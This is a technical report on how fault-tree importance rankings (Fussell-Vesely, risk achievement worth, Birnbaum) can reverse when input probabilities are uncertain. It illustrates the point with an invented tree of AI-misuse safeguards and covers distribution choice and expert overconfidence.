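# Rank reversals of importance measures when input probabilities are uncertain

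## Fault trees, importance measures and uncertain probabilities

Fault tree analysis identifies which combinations of failures can cause an accident and estimates how probable that accident is. Engineers apply it to nuclear plants, spacecraft and chemical works. They usually then rank the individual failures with an importance measure, a number that expresses how much one failure matters to the accident, and use the ranking to decide what to inspect, repair or redesign first. The ranking depends on the probability the analyst enters for each failure. For rare failures, that probability may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and other equally plausible values can change the order.

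### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

According to *An introduction to fault tree analysis*, Watson, at Bell Telephone Labs, devised fault tree analysis in the 1960s for the launch control system of the Minuteman nuclear missile. Importance measures came later. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) became one of the main users of fault tree analysis. It put more than 200 of its staff and contractors through a course on the technique, which Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) turned into a reference, *Fault Tree Handbook*.

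To build a fault tree, the analyst starts with the accident, called the top event, and identifies its possible direct causes, then the possible causes of each of those. The search stops at basic events, which are failures simple enough to have their own probabilities. NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013) gives the example of a skydiver. The top event is the failure of the reserve parachute, and the causes below it include a tangled chute, a broken rip cord and a dead battery. Logic gates connect the levels. An event above an OR gate occurs if any one of its causes does, while an event above an AND gate requires all of them.

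Once the tree is complete, software reduces it to its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that together cause the top event. *Tools for analyzing epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic risk analysis* (Laitonen, Losoi and colleagues, 2013) uses the formula TOP = A + B·C, where the plus sign means OR and the dot means AND. Its minimal cut sets are {A} and {B, C}. The pair {A, B} also causes the top event, but it is not minimal because A alone is enough.

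### A small tree of AI misuse

In this example, the top event is that someone succeeds in using an AI model to make a dangerous substance. This can happen in two ways. In the first, the model fails to refuse the request (R), the developer's monitoring misses the conversation (M), and supplier screening fails to stop the order for materials (G). In the second, the attacker obtains stolen model weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model (W), and supplier screening again fails (G). Someone running a stolen copy does not need to get past the developer's refusals or monitoring, so the minimal cut sets are {R, M, G} and {W, G}.

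Suppose the median estimates for one determined attempt are 0.03 for R, 0.05 for M, 0.0005 for W and 0.1 for G. These numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

If the four failures are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of its members:

- {R, M, G}: 0.03 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00015
- {W, G}: 0.0005 × 0.1 = 0.00005

The top-event probability, written T below, is about 0.0002, or one attempt in 5,000. Adding the two products slightly overstates it, because both routes could be open at once, but the error is under a tenth of a percent at probabilities this small. The assumption of independence is less safe, because an attacker skilled enough to talk a model out of refusing may also be good at avoiding the monitors.

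### What the importance measures measure

Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) is the share of the top-event probability that comes from minimal cut sets containing the event:

$$FV_i = \frac{P(\text{at least one minimal cut set containing } i \text{ occurs})}{T}$$

FV is the probability, given that the accident has happened, that event *i* was contributing to it. Lambert's doctoral thesis, *Fault Trees for Decision Making in Systems Analysis* (Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, 1975), uses the word "contributing" because two cut sets may have failed together, in which case repairing one component would not restore the system. The NRC glossary instead defines FV by the fall in risk when the event's probability goes to zero. For R the first definition gives 0.7503 and the second 0.7499, so the choice makes little difference here.

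Risk achievement worth (RAW) is the top-event probability if the event is certain to occur, divided by its present value:

$$RAW_i = \frac{T(p_i = 1)}{T}$$

It shows how much worse things would get if a safeguard were gone. The name is not quite settled. The NRC training lecture *Uncertainty and Uncertainties* uses "risk achievement worth" only for the difference between the two probabilities and has another name for the ratio. The difference and the ratio rank the events in the same order, since T is the same for all of them.

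Birnbaum importance, which dates from 1969, is the rate at which the top-event probability changes with the event's own probability:

$$B_i = \frac{\partial T}{\partial p_i} = T(p_i = 1) - T(p_i = 0)$$

The two expressions are equal because, when the events are independent, T is a linear function of each event's probability. For the same reason, as Lambert notes, an event's Birnbaum importance does not depend on that event's own probability. It is the probability that the other events are in a state where this event determines whether the accident happens. For W this is nearly 0.1, because a theft of the weights is almost always decisive when screening fails.

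Entering the medians as fixed values gives the point ranking of the example.

| Event | Median | FV | RAW | Birnbaum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, model refusal fails | 0.03 | 0.75 | about 25 | 0.005 |
| M, monitoring fails | 0.05 | 0.75 | about 15 | 0.003 |
| W, weights stolen | 0.0005 | 0.25 | about 500 | about 0.1 |
| G, outside screening fails | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 0.002 |

Ranked by FV, G comes first, R and M tie for second, and W comes last. Ranked by RAW, the order is W, R, M, G. G and W swap places even though both rankings use the same probabilities.

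To a close approximation, FV is $p_i B_i / T$ and RAW is $1 + (1 - p_i) B_i / T$. FV multiplies the Birnbaum importance by the event's own probability, so W's tiny probability makes its FV small. RAW replaces that factor with $1 - p_i$, which is close to one for any rare event, so it usually ranks events much as Birnbaum importance does. Both rankings are right, but they have different uses. A developer can use FV to see where today's risk comes from, and little of it comes from weight theft. RAW is the better guide to which protection it would be worst to lose, and by that measure the security of the weights comes far ahead of everything else.

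This disagreement between measures would remain even if all four probabilities were known exactly. An example from the software company PTC shows this effect separately from the effect of changing probabilities. Its tree has six components in two groups of three, and the system fails when any two components in the same group fail. At 100 time units, component B1 ranks last on Birnbaum importance but ties with another component for third on FV, which is again a difference between measures. Birnbaum rankings also change over time. Component A3 ranks first at time 1, but A1 and A2 have both overtaken it by time 100. Only the failure probabilities have changed, in this case because the parts age. The probabilities used in an analysis can also change because they were uncertain to begin with.

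### Chance and lack of knowledge

Risk analysts distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which is about whether an event will happen when its probability is known, from epistemic uncertainty, which is about what the probability is. In the NRC lecture's example of a relief valve, the number of times the valve will operate before it fails is a matter of chance, which no amount of study can remove. Engineers know the valve's true failure rate to varying degrees, and more data would help. Analysts usually describe epistemic uncertainty with a probability distribution over the failure probability. They often summarise the distribution's width by an error factor, the 95th percentile divided by the median.

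Similar point values can rest on very different amounts of data. In the lecture's figures, explosive valves failed 3 times in 713 trials, and emergency diesel generators failed 214 times in 75,452. The two rates are close, at roughly 0.4% and 0.3%, but one more or one fewer valve failure would have shifted the valve rate by a third.

In the misuse example, whether monitoring catches a particular attempt is a matter of chance. Its miss rate, which might be one attempt in twenty or one in a hundred, is an epistemic uncertainty, and staged attacks could narrow the range. Whether an uncertainty counts as chance or as a gap in knowledge depends partly on the question. The lecture illustrates this with cracks in welds. The local condition of the metal is a matter of chance for a weld picked at random, but an inspector could in principle find out the condition of one particular weld. Similarly,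 attackers' skill is a matter of chance if the analyst has in mind an attacker drawn from all possible attackers, but a gap in knowledge if the concern is one known group.

Older nuclear work contains a case where such a gap determines a ranking. Lambert goes through the calculations of the Reactor Safety Study, a large American assessment of the 1970s on which he had worked as a fault tree analyst. One system in the study sprays water inside the containment building after a pipe break. The crew can disable it by leaving two manual valves open after a test, and the analysts put the probability of leaving one of them open at 0.01. The probability of leaving both open is 0.0001 if the two errors are independent and 0.01 if the first always leads to the second. The study settled on 0.001, halfway between on a logarithmic scale. It also gave a probability of 0.001 to another human error that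 disables the system, miscalibrating all the sensors that start the spray. The valve error is ten times as probable as the miscalibration at the top of its range and a tenth as probable at the bottom. Which error ranked first in importance would therefore have depended on a judgement about how likely a crew that left one valve open was to leave the other open too.

The NRC lecture counts doubt about the model and its completeness as epistemic uncertainty, along with doubt about probability values. Lambert lists oversight and omission as a major disadvantage of fault trees. If attackers have a third route that is missing from the tree, changing the values of R, M, W and G will not reveal it. Work on rank reversals mostly takes the tree as given and varies the numbers in it.

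### Order changes and rank reversals

Suppose monitoring is more reliable than the median estimate, so that M is 0.01 instead of the 0.05 used in the point ranking, and the other three values stay the same. The route through refusal and monitoring now contributes 0.00003, and the route through stolen weights still contributes 0.00005. FV becomes 0.375 for R and M and 0.625 for W, so weight theft moves from last place to second. The RAW order of R and M also reverses, with R falling from 25 to about 13 and M rising from 15 to about 38. Monitoring gains rank by becoming more reliable because RAW measures how much the risk would rise if monitoring were lost, and that rise is larger when monitoring rarely fails.

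Each of these is an order change, meaning that two events are in the opposite order to the point ranking for one set of values. A wide enough search will often find an order change, so a single one proves little, and what matters is how often they occur. Suppose a computer draws 1,000 sets of values from the distributions that describe the analyst's uncertainty, and R ranks above W on FV in 700 of them. The other 300 draws are order changes, but the point ranking's order still holds in most draws. If R ranked above W in only 400 draws, the pair would be a rank reversal, meaning a pair whose point-ranking order holds in fewer than half of the draws. The order in the analyst's table would then be the less probable one, given the analyst's own beliefs.

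According to *Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization of Probabilistic Safety Assessment Model* (2008), rankings in practice usually come from a single calculation at base-case values. The paper also quotes the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, under which plant operators should make sure that uncertainty in the data does not affect which components are classed as more or less significant.

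Uncertain probabilities are arguably less of a concern when fault trees are used for comparison. Lambert held that fault trees are most useful for relative results precisely because failure data are poor. An analyst may have no idea how often a motor-operated valve fails to open, but still be fairly confident that it does so a thousand times more often than it ruptures. An error common to all the estimates would then not distort a comparison.

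That is true between cut sets of the same size, but it fails in the misuse example, where one cut set has three members and the other has two. Dividing all four medians by the same number reduces the probability of the larger cut set more. At a factor of three the two cut sets are equally probable, and beyond it W overtakes R and M on FV. An expert who judged every ratio correctly but overestimated every probability by a factor of four would still have put these events in the wrong order.

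Lambert did not assume the relative results were reliable either. The Reactor Safety Study had already assigned lognormal distributions to its failure rates and run a thousand random trials per system to find the spread in system unavailability. In two sentences near the end of his thesis, Lambert proposed as future work that his computer program for importance measures should also accept distributions for the failure rates and "use Monte Carlo simulation to determine the spread in the importance rankings". According to the 2008 paper *Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization of Probabilistic Safety Assessment Model*, Modarres and Agarwal gave the first systematic treatment in 1996. The 2008 paper supplemented the point ranking with a table that gives, for every pair of components, the probability that one is more important than the other.

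## Finding which comparisons can change order

Analysts usually estimate these pairwise probabilities by sampling thousands of sets of input values, but it helps to write each comparison as a formula first. For some pairs of events, the formula shows that no set of input probabilities can change the order, so sampling is unnecessary. For others, it shows which input probabilities matter, often only two or three, and sometimes gives the pairwise probability directly.

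### Cancelling what two events share

To compare two events, subtract one importance value from the other and remove whatever they have in common. In the misuse example, R belongs to the cut set {R, M, G} and W to the cut set {W, G}. If each letter also stands for the probability of its event, then

$$FV_R - FV_W = \frac{RMG}{T} - \frac{WG}{T} = \frac{G}{T}\,(RM - W)$$

G and T are both positive, so they affect the size of the difference but not its sign. R ranks above W on FV whenever R × M is greater than W. At the medians, R × M is 0.0015 and W is 0.0005, a ratio of three. The NRC glossary's definition of FV leads to the same condition.

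Uncertainty about G therefore cannot change this order. Suppose supplier screening has an error factor of 10. Its failure probability then ranges from 0.01 at the 5th percentile to 1 at the 95th, and the probability of the accident varies a hundredfold with it, but the order of R and W stays the same. Better data on screening would greatly help a developer estimate the total risk, but would not help determine which of these two failures contributes more to it.

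The cancellation depends on both routes having the same G. Someone capable of stealing model weights may also be better at getting past a supplier's checks than someone who has talked a chatbot into helping. A tree that allowed for this would need two screening probabilities, and the comparison would become R × M × G₁ against W × G₂. An error in the screening probabilities would then cancel only if it scaled both by the same factor.

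Toppila and Salo (2012), in *Prioritizing Failure Events in Fault Tree Analysis Using Interval-valued Probability Estimates*, work through a larger case, as part of a method for ranking events when only bounds on the probabilities are available. Their system has seven components, each with a failure probability of 0.02, and eight minimal cut sets. Component 1 has an FV of 0.5 and component 5 an FV of about 0.02. Each of the two appears in four cut sets, and two of those contain both, so the products for the shared cut sets cancel. With the FV numerators written as sums of cut-set products, as Toppila and Salo write them, the sign of the difference depends on

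$$p_1p_3p_7 + p_1p_4p_7 - p_2p_3p_5p_6 - p_2p_4p_5p_6 = (p_3 + p_4)(p_1p_7 - p_2p_5p_6)$$

The factorisation on the right also removes components 3 and 4, which their slides leave in. The order then depends only on how $p_1p_7$, which is 0.0004, compares with $p_2p_5p_6$, which is 0.000008. The first product is 50 times the second, so the order can stay the same despite quite large errors in the five remaining probabilities.

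### Orders that hold at every probability

Two events have a structural order if the difference between their importance values is always zero or never negative, whatever the probabilities. This order or tie follows from the logic of the tree, so wide error factors and correlated inputs cannot change it.

Events that appear in exactly the same minimal cut sets tie on FV, because the numerator of the FV formula is the same for each. PTC's *Fussell-Vesely Importance* describes the simplest case, a tree with a single AND gate. Its only minimal cut set contains every event, so every event has an FV of 1. In the misuse example, R and M always appear together, so they would still tie in the point ranking even if the median for one of them were a hundred times too high.

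If event A is in every cut set that contains event B, A's FV is at least as high as B's. Whenever a cut set containing R occurs, one containing G occurs too, so G's FV cannot be lower than R's. The same is true for M and W, so G ranks first or joint first on FV whatever its probability.

Together, these two rules leave only two possible FV rankings, apart from further ties. G comes first in both, with R and M tied. R and M rank above W if R × M exceeds W, and below W if R × M is less than W.

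RAW has different ties. Events that feed the same OR gate and appear nowhere else in the tree have equal RAW, because any one of them is enough to trigger the gate. Laitonen and Niemelä's *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs* gives the example of a water line that fails if its pipe, valve or pump fails, with probabilities of 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.01 respectively. All three have a RAW of 98.9, while their FVs run from about 0.001 for the pipe to 0.989 for the pump. Borgonovo and Smith's *Composite Multilinearity, Epistemic Uncertainty and Risk Achievement Worth* (2012) gives 1/T as the RAW of any event that causes the accident on its own.

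Software can hide such a tie. Laitonen and Niemelä then add a second valve and pump in parallel with the originals. The original valve and pump still feed a single OR gate, so they should still tie, but the table for the new system gives the valve a RAW of 53.1 and the pump 52.6. The values differ because Laitonen and Niemelä, for simplicity, use a shortcut found in some programs. They set the event's probability to one without simplifying the list of cut sets again. Once the valve has certainly failed, a pump failure on the same line adds nothing, but the unsimplified list still counts it. The exact RAW is about 52.6 for both.

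Even a 1% gap between values matters when an analyst counts how often each order occurs. The shortcut ranks the valve above the pump whenever the valve is less likely to fail. Since the pump is a hundred times more likely to fail, a sampling run with error factors of 10 would put the valve ahead in almost every draw, and the analyst might report near certainty about an order that does not exist. Borgonovo and Smith state that setting the probability to one is correct if the failures are independent and the calculation does not use the rare-event approximation, which adds up the cut-set probabilities.

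W and R also have a structural order on RAW, though not a tie:

$$RAW_W - RAW_R = \frac{G(1-M)(1-W)}{T}$$

None of these factors can be negative, so W never has a lower RAW than R. Replacing M with R in the formula gives the same result for W and M. Once W has occurred, it makes no difference whether R occurs. Whenever one event makes another irrelevant in this way, the first event's RAW is at least as high as the second's.

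The ranges of the two RAW values can still overlap. If R is 0.3 and M is 0.5, with W at its median, W has a RAW of 6.6 and R has 3.3. If R is 0.003 and W is 0.00005, with M at its median, W has a RAW of about 5,000 and R has about 250. R's value in the second case is far above W's value in the first, but R is below W in both cases. Borgonovo and Smith plot RAW ranges for a model of a NASA lunar mission and conclude from their overlap that a decision-maker cannot separate important events from unimportant ones with certainty. Overlap alone does not establish this, because the same uncertainty may move both values.

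Results from the mathematical literature on the importance of positions in a system also need care here. *Pairwise Rearrangements in Reliability Structures* (Koutras, Papadopoulos and Papastavridis, 1994) treats one position as more critical than another if the more reliable of two parts should always go there. Boland, Proschan and Tong had proposed a simple test in 1989, which counts position *i* as at least as critical as *j* if every minimal cut set containing *j* also contains *i*. That test misses some pairs, but Koutras and colleagues proved an exact one. Position *i* is more critical if replacing *j* with *i* in a minimal cut set that contains *j* but not *i* always gives a set that causes the accident, and the reverse replacement sometimes does not.

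The simpler test misses the pair W and R because they share no cut set. Replacing R with W in {R, M, G} gives {W, M, G}, which still causes the accident, while replacing W with R in {W, G} gives {R, G}, which does not. W is therefore the more critical position, but at the medians it has the lower FV. Hwang (2005) shows in *A Hierarchy of Importance Indices* that a more critical position has at least as high an FV when every component has the same failure probability. With a common probability *p*, the comparison in the misuse tree would be *p* for W against *p*² for R and M, so W could never have the lower FV. The medians, however, range from 0.0005 to 0.1. A more critical position can also have the lower RAW. G is more critical than W by the same test, but W's RAW is about fifty times as large.

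### Events behind the same AND gate

R and M tie on FV but not on Birnbaum importance:

$$B_R = GM(1-W) \qquad B_M = GR(1-W)$$

In an AND pair like this one, Birnbaum importance ranks the less likely failure first, so R ranks above M when M is more likely. If monitoring misses a lot, the system depends almost entirely on the model's refusal.

RAW orders the pair in the same way. For a system that fails only when all its components fail, Borgonovo and Smith derive a RAW of 1/*q*, where *q* is the component's failure probability. The most reliable component therefore has the highest RAW. (Their accompanying sentence gives that place to the most unreliable component, which contradicts the formula.)

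The structural orders for Birnbaum importance differ slightly from those for RAW. W ranks above R on Birnbaum as long as M(1 + R − W) is less than 1. That holds whenever monitoring misses fewer than half of the attempts, but it could fail for a very poor monitor. An order can therefore hold over every plausible value without being structural, which is just as good in practice. *Comparing Birnbaum Importance Measure of System Components* (Meng, 2004) develops criteria for comparing components on this measure when their reliabilities are unknown.

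For the misuse tree, the comparisons reduce to the following.

| Pair | What decides the FV order | What decides the RAW order |
|---|---|---|
| R and M | Always a tie | The less probable event ranks higher |
| R and W | R × M against W | W is never lower |
| M and W | R × M against W | W is never lower |
| G and W | G is never lower | G against the chance that either route is open, about R × M + W |
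| G and R | G is never lower | All four probabilities; R can be higher only if it is less probable than G |
| G and M | G is never lower | All four probabilities; M can be higher only if it is less probable than G |

W ranks above G on RAW when G is the larger quantity in that row, because W becomes decisive once screening fails. At the medians, the two quantities are 0.1 and 0.002.

### Why RAW orders tend to be steadier

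Laitonen and Niemelä write the total risk as a straight line in one event's probability, T = *ap* + *b*. The term *ap* covers the cut sets that contain the event, and *b* covers the rest. The two measures are then

$$FV = \frac{ap}{ap+b} \qquad RAW = \frac{a+b}{ap+b}$$

FV and RAW both have T as the denominator, so it cancels in any comparison between two events. The event with the larger *ap* ranks higher by FV, and the event with the larger *a* + *b* ranks higher by RAW. The sum *a* + *b* doesn't include the event's own probability, which for a rare failure is often the least certain number in the calculation.

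Suppose the probability of weight theft, W, is 0.005, ten times the median estimate. Its FV rises from 0.25 to 0.77, passing those of R and M. Its RAW falls from about 500 to 154, but only because T has grown, and W still ranks first. W is also part of the *b* term for R and M, so their RAWs fall below that of G, which stays at 10.

The large gaps between RAW values also help keep their order stable. RAW depends mainly on how many other failures still have to happen, and each of these can separate two events by a factor of ten or more. RAW orders were likewise more stable than FV orders in the research-reactor case in *Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization of Probabilistic Safety Assessment Model*.

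R and M are an exception to this tendency, because FV is the steadier measure for two events behind the same AND gate. Each one's *a* contains the other's probability, so multiplying *a* by the event's own probability gives the same product for both, and their FVs are always tied. Their RAW order depends on which event has the smaller probability, and it can reverse because the two estimates, 0.03 and 0.05, are close and uncertain.

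### A formula for independent lognormal inputs

Sampling is unnecessary when a comparison only asks which of two products of probabilities is larger and the probabilities have independent lognormal distributions. The logarithm of a lognormal variable has a normal distribution, so taking logarithms turns each product into a sum of independent normal variables, which is also normal.

Let X and Y be the two sides of the comparison. X is larger than Y when X/Y is greater than one. Mechanical engineers take the same step when they compare the strength of a part with the load on it, as in Auburn University's *Interference Theory for Stress and Strength*. The logarithm of X/Y is normal, its mean is the logarithm of the ratio of the medians, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. Therefore

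$$P(X > Y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(m_X/m_Y)}{\sqrt{\sigma_X^2+\sigma_Y^2}}\right)$$

Here *m* is a median, σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. An error factor EF gives σ = ln(EF)/1.645, since 1.645 is the 95th percentile of the standard normal distribution. If one side is a product, its median is the product of the factors' medians, and its σ² is the sum of the factors' σ² values.

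The median of R × M is 3 times that of W, and the comparison involves three variances. With an error factor of 10 on each input, σ is 1.40 and the square root of the summed variances is 2.42. The logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so *z* is 0.45 and the probability that R ranks above W on FV is 67%.

The table repeats this calculation for other error factors, with all three inputs sharing the same error factor. It also gives the ratio of medians needed for 90% confidence in an order. All these figures, and the other percentages below, were calculated for this report from the formula and the invented medians, not taken from a study.

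| Error factor of each input | Probability that R × M exceeds W (ratio 3) | Ratio needed for 90%, two single events | Ratio needed for 90%, R × M against W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83% | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 67% | 13 | 22 |
| 30 | 62% | 42 | 98 |
| 100 | 59% | 160 | 500 |

A threefold difference is a fairly good guide to the order when the error factor is 3, but a poor one when it is 10. The ratio needed for 90% confidence in the order grows quickly as uncertain probabilities are added to the comparison, because each adds its own variance. At an error factor of 10, the medians of two single events must differ by a factor of about 13, and R × M must be about 22 times W.

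The same formula quantifies the difference between FV and RAW. Suppose an accident can happen by two routes, one requiring failures U and V and the other X and Y. The FV order of U and X depends on whether U × V exceeds X × Y, which involves four uncertain probabilities. Their RAW order depends almost entirely on whether V exceeds Y. If V has ten times the median of Y, U and X have equal medians, and every error factor is 10, U ranks above X in about 79% of cases on FV and 88% on RAW. For R and M, whose RAW order depends on a ratio of only 5 to 3, the point ranking has just a 60% probability of holding.

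Because variances add, the input with the widest distribution soon accounts for most of the uncertainty as the others narrow. Suppose the developer runs enough staged attacks to reduce the error factors of R and M from 10 to 3, while W's stays at 10. The probability that R ranks above W on FV rises only from 67% to 74%, and W now accounts for more than two-thirds of the remaining variance.

No probability in the table falls below 50%. When the point values are medians, more uncertainty can bring the probability that R ranks above W close to 50% but not below it, so it cannot cause a rank reversal. It can cause one if the analyst enters means instead. The mean of a lognormal distribution is $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ times its median, so converting means to medians divides R × M by this factor twice and W only once. If 0.03, 0.05 and 0.0005 were means, the probability that R ranks above W would be 52%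 at an error factor of 10 and 39% at 30. The second case is a rank reversal, although the point ranking is the same as before.

Even for products, the formula needs extra variance terms when inputs are correlated. It also assumes lognormal distributions, which have no upper bound, whereas a probability cannot exceed one. With a median of 0.05, M would exceed one in about 7% of draws at an error factor of 30 and 14% at 100, so the last two rows of the table are rough. The formula does not work for sums, because a sum of lognormal variables is not lognormal. The RAW order of G and W depends on the sum R × M + W, so the analyst has to sample for that pair, and for G against R or M.

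## Setting distributions for the input probabilities

The probability that one event outranks another depends on the distributions the analyst gives the inputs. For R and W, reducing every error factor from 10 to 3 raised confidence in the FV order from 67% to 83%. The analyst chooses a distribution family, width and central value for each input, then decides which inputs should vary together.

### Distribution families

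The NRC lecture lists the lognormal, beta and gamma distributions as typical choices. A lognormal suits an estimate that could be too high or too low by the same factor, which is how people tend to think about uncertainty in rare failures.

A beta distribution runs from 0 to 1 and suits probabilities estimated from counts. If the analyst starts with a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b* and then observes *x* failures in *n* trials, the updated distribution is also beta, with parameters *a* + *x* and *b* + *n* − *x*. Analysts can use the gamma distribution in the same way for failure rates per hour.

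Distributions based on failure counts are usually narrow. Setting *a* and *b* both to ½ is a common choice that adds little information to the data. It gives the explosive valves, which failed 3 times in 713 trials, a 90% range of 0.0015 to 0.0098, with a 95th percentile only 2.2 times the median. For the emergency diesel generators, with 214 failures, that ratio is about 1.1. *Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization of Probabilistic Safety Assessment Model* uses much wider distributions, with an error factor of 10 for every basic event in its research-reactor model.

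A beta distribution poorly describes a guess that could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. For a rare event, a beta distribution with *a* = ½ has a 95th percentile about 8 times its median, but its 5th percentile is less than a hundredth of the median, and few experts mean a lower range that wide when they say "a factor of ten".

A uniform distribution assumes a good deal, though some analysts use it when they know only the bounds, on the grounds that it assumes nothing. A uniform distribution from 0.001 to 0.1 puts 91% of its mass above 0.01, so using it amounts to assuming that the failure is probably common. In *Open Conceptual Questions in the Application of Uncertainty Analysis in PRA Logic*, Guarro (2014) discusses a second problem, that uniform inputs do not give a uniform result. If A is uniform between 0.2 and 0.4 and B between 0.3 and 0.5, their product lies between 0.06 and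 0.2, but its distribution peaks in the middle, so an analyst who claims to know nothing about the inputs still ends up treating some values of the product as more likely than others.

The same thing happens with a system that fails if either of two components fails. Uniform distributions from 0 to 1 on both components imply a mean failure probability of 0.75 for the system before any testing. Guarro supposes ten tests in which the first component fails once and the second never does. Updating the components separately gives a mean of 0.24 for the system, while starting from a uniform distribution on the system itself gives 0.17. Guarro explains that the two calculations began from different beliefs. The component distributions have to be consistent with what the analyst believes about the system.

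The developer in the misuse example can use this as a check. With independent error factors of 10, the route through refusal, monitoring and screening has a median probability of 0.00015 and a 95th percentile of about 0.008, or one attempt in 120. If the developer has good reason to think fewer than one attempt in 1,000 could succeed this way, the three input distributions are too wide or too high, even if each looked reasonable alone.

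### Probabilities above 1

Supplier screening (G) has a median failure probability of 0.1. A lognormal distribution with this median and an error factor of 10 has its 95th percentile at exactly 1, so 5% of its values are above 1, which is impossible for a probability.

These impossible values can create false order changes. In the misuse tree, the RAW of G is 1/G, so a draw of G = 2 gives a RAW of 0.5, which would mean that certain failure of screening halves the risk. The structural orders can also break. When a draw of M exceeds 1, the factor 1 − M in the RAW difference between W and R becomes negative, and R appears to rank above W.

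The simplest remedy is to cap the value at 1. This keeps the median, but screening is then certain to fail in 5% of draws. Another option is to redraw any value above 1, which shifts the whole distribution down slightly.

A logit-normal distribution avoids the problem by applying the error factor to the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), instead of the probability. The probability stays below 1 however large the odds are. (The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and it has a normal distribution here.) A probability of 0.1 corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying and dividing the odds by 10 gives 10 to 9 and 1 to 90, which are probabilities of 0.53 and 0.011.

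| Treatment of G | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, untreated | 0.010 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Capped at 1 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Values above 1 redrawn | 0.010 | 0.092 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Logit-normal | 0.011 | 0.100 | 0.53 | 0.16 |

The choice hardly matters for W, because the odds and the probability of a rare event are almost equal. For a safeguard that often fails, the treatments differ mainly at the upper end of the distribution. In that case, it is best to ask the expert how high the failure probability could plausibly be and fit the distribution to the answer.

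### From percentiles to a distribution

Structured expert judgment is a family of methods for collecting estimates from specialists and testing them. According to *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025), a typical panel has about 11 experts. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each unknown quantity and for about 14 calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know.

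A median and an error factor define a lognormal distribution, so having three percentiles also lets an analyst check whether a lognormal fits. If the distribution is lognormal, the median divided by the 5th percentile equals the 95th percentile divided by the median. An example in the NRC lecture is the actual speed at which fire spreads along cables divided by the speed a reference model predicts. Its 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 3.8, 14.8 and 56.9. These give ratios of 3.9 and 3.8, so a lognormal fits well.

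Experts' answers are often lopsided. Suppose an expert gives 0.005, 0.03 and 0.1 as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of R, the chance that the model fails to refuse. The median is 6 times the 5th percentile, but the 95th percentile is only 3.3 times the median. A lognormal that matches the 5th and 95th percentiles has an error factor of 4.5 and a median of 0.022. If the analyst keeps the median at 0.03 with the same error factor, the 90% range becomes 0.007 to 0.13, which is higher than the expert's range at both ends. The choice affects the ranking, since R × M is 2.2 times W with the first distribution and 3 times W with the second.

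More flexible distributions can match all three percentiles. A piecewise uniform distribution spreads probability evenly between adjacent percentiles, while a metalog can fit a smooth curve through them. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) evaluates both types on 6,864 expert estimates from 49 studies. The median and approximate width usually affect a ranking more than the exact shape between the percentiles.

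### How often experts' ranges miss the true value

Ranges from experts tend to be too narrow. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that people's 90% ranges typically contain the true value only about half the time. They asked information technology professionals and students at UC San Diego about the IT industry and the university. The professionals' ranges had midpoints closer to the truth, but the two groups were about equally overconfident.

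Narrower intervals have the same problem. In a 1969 report quoted in *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), Alpert and Raiffa looked at ranges that should have contained half of the true values, but twice as many values fell outside as inside.

An analyst can get better-calibrated ranges by asking the expert for four things in order: a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit, a best guess, and a confidence that the range contains the true value. Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study in which 80% ranges obtained this way contained the true value 68.1% of the time, which is still too low but much closer to 80%.

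These hit rates show roughly how much wider an expert's distribution should be. If errors are lognormal and centred on the expert's median, a 90% range that contains the true value half the time is too narrow by a factor of 2.4 on the logarithmic scale. The table gives the same calculation for the other two results.

| Stated range | True values inside | Increase needed in σ | An EF of 3 becomes | An EF of 10 becomes |
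|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 50% | 2.4 times | 15 | 275 |
| 50% | about 33% | 1.6 times | 5.6 | 37 |
| 80%, four-step procedure | 68% | 1.3 times | 4.1 | 19 |

The corrections are large even for cautious experts. If the experts in the misuse example gave an error factor of 3 and the first row applied to them, the probability that R ranks above W would fall from 83% to 65%. The corrected error factor of 275 shows the risk of applying a general hit rate mechanically, since someone who already gives a hundredfold range may be less overconfident than the average student.

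*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports a large set of structured expert judgment data, covering 530 experts working in their own fields and 580 calibration questions. About three-quarters of the experts failed a test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level. The test counts how many true values fall below the expert's 5th percentile, between each pair of adjacent percentiles and above the 95th. It then calculates how likely a mismatch with the expected counts at least as large as the one observed would be if the expert's probabilities were right. If an accurate expert gave 90% ranges for ten quantities, four or more of the true values would fall outside them only about 1.3% of the time.

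The three-quarters figure is the share of experts who failed the test, not the share of ranges that missed the true value. An expert can also fail because too many true values fall on one side of the median. Lin and Bier (2008), in *A study of expert overconfidence*, analysed roughly 5,000 individual 90% ranges from an earlier version of the same data collection. They found significant differences in overconfidence among studies, among experts and among questions within a study, so no single correction suits everyone.

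Some people appear to be consistently more overconfident than others. *True Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2013) reports such stable differences among students, professional traders and investment bankers. In Cooke's 40 panels, whether a 90% range contained the true value depended more on the expert than on the question. An expert whose ranges are too narrow on the calibration questions is therefore likely to give ranges that are too narrow for the safeguards, and the analyst can widen all the safeguard ranges by the same factor. This lowers confidence in every order without changing the order of the medians.

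### Medians and means

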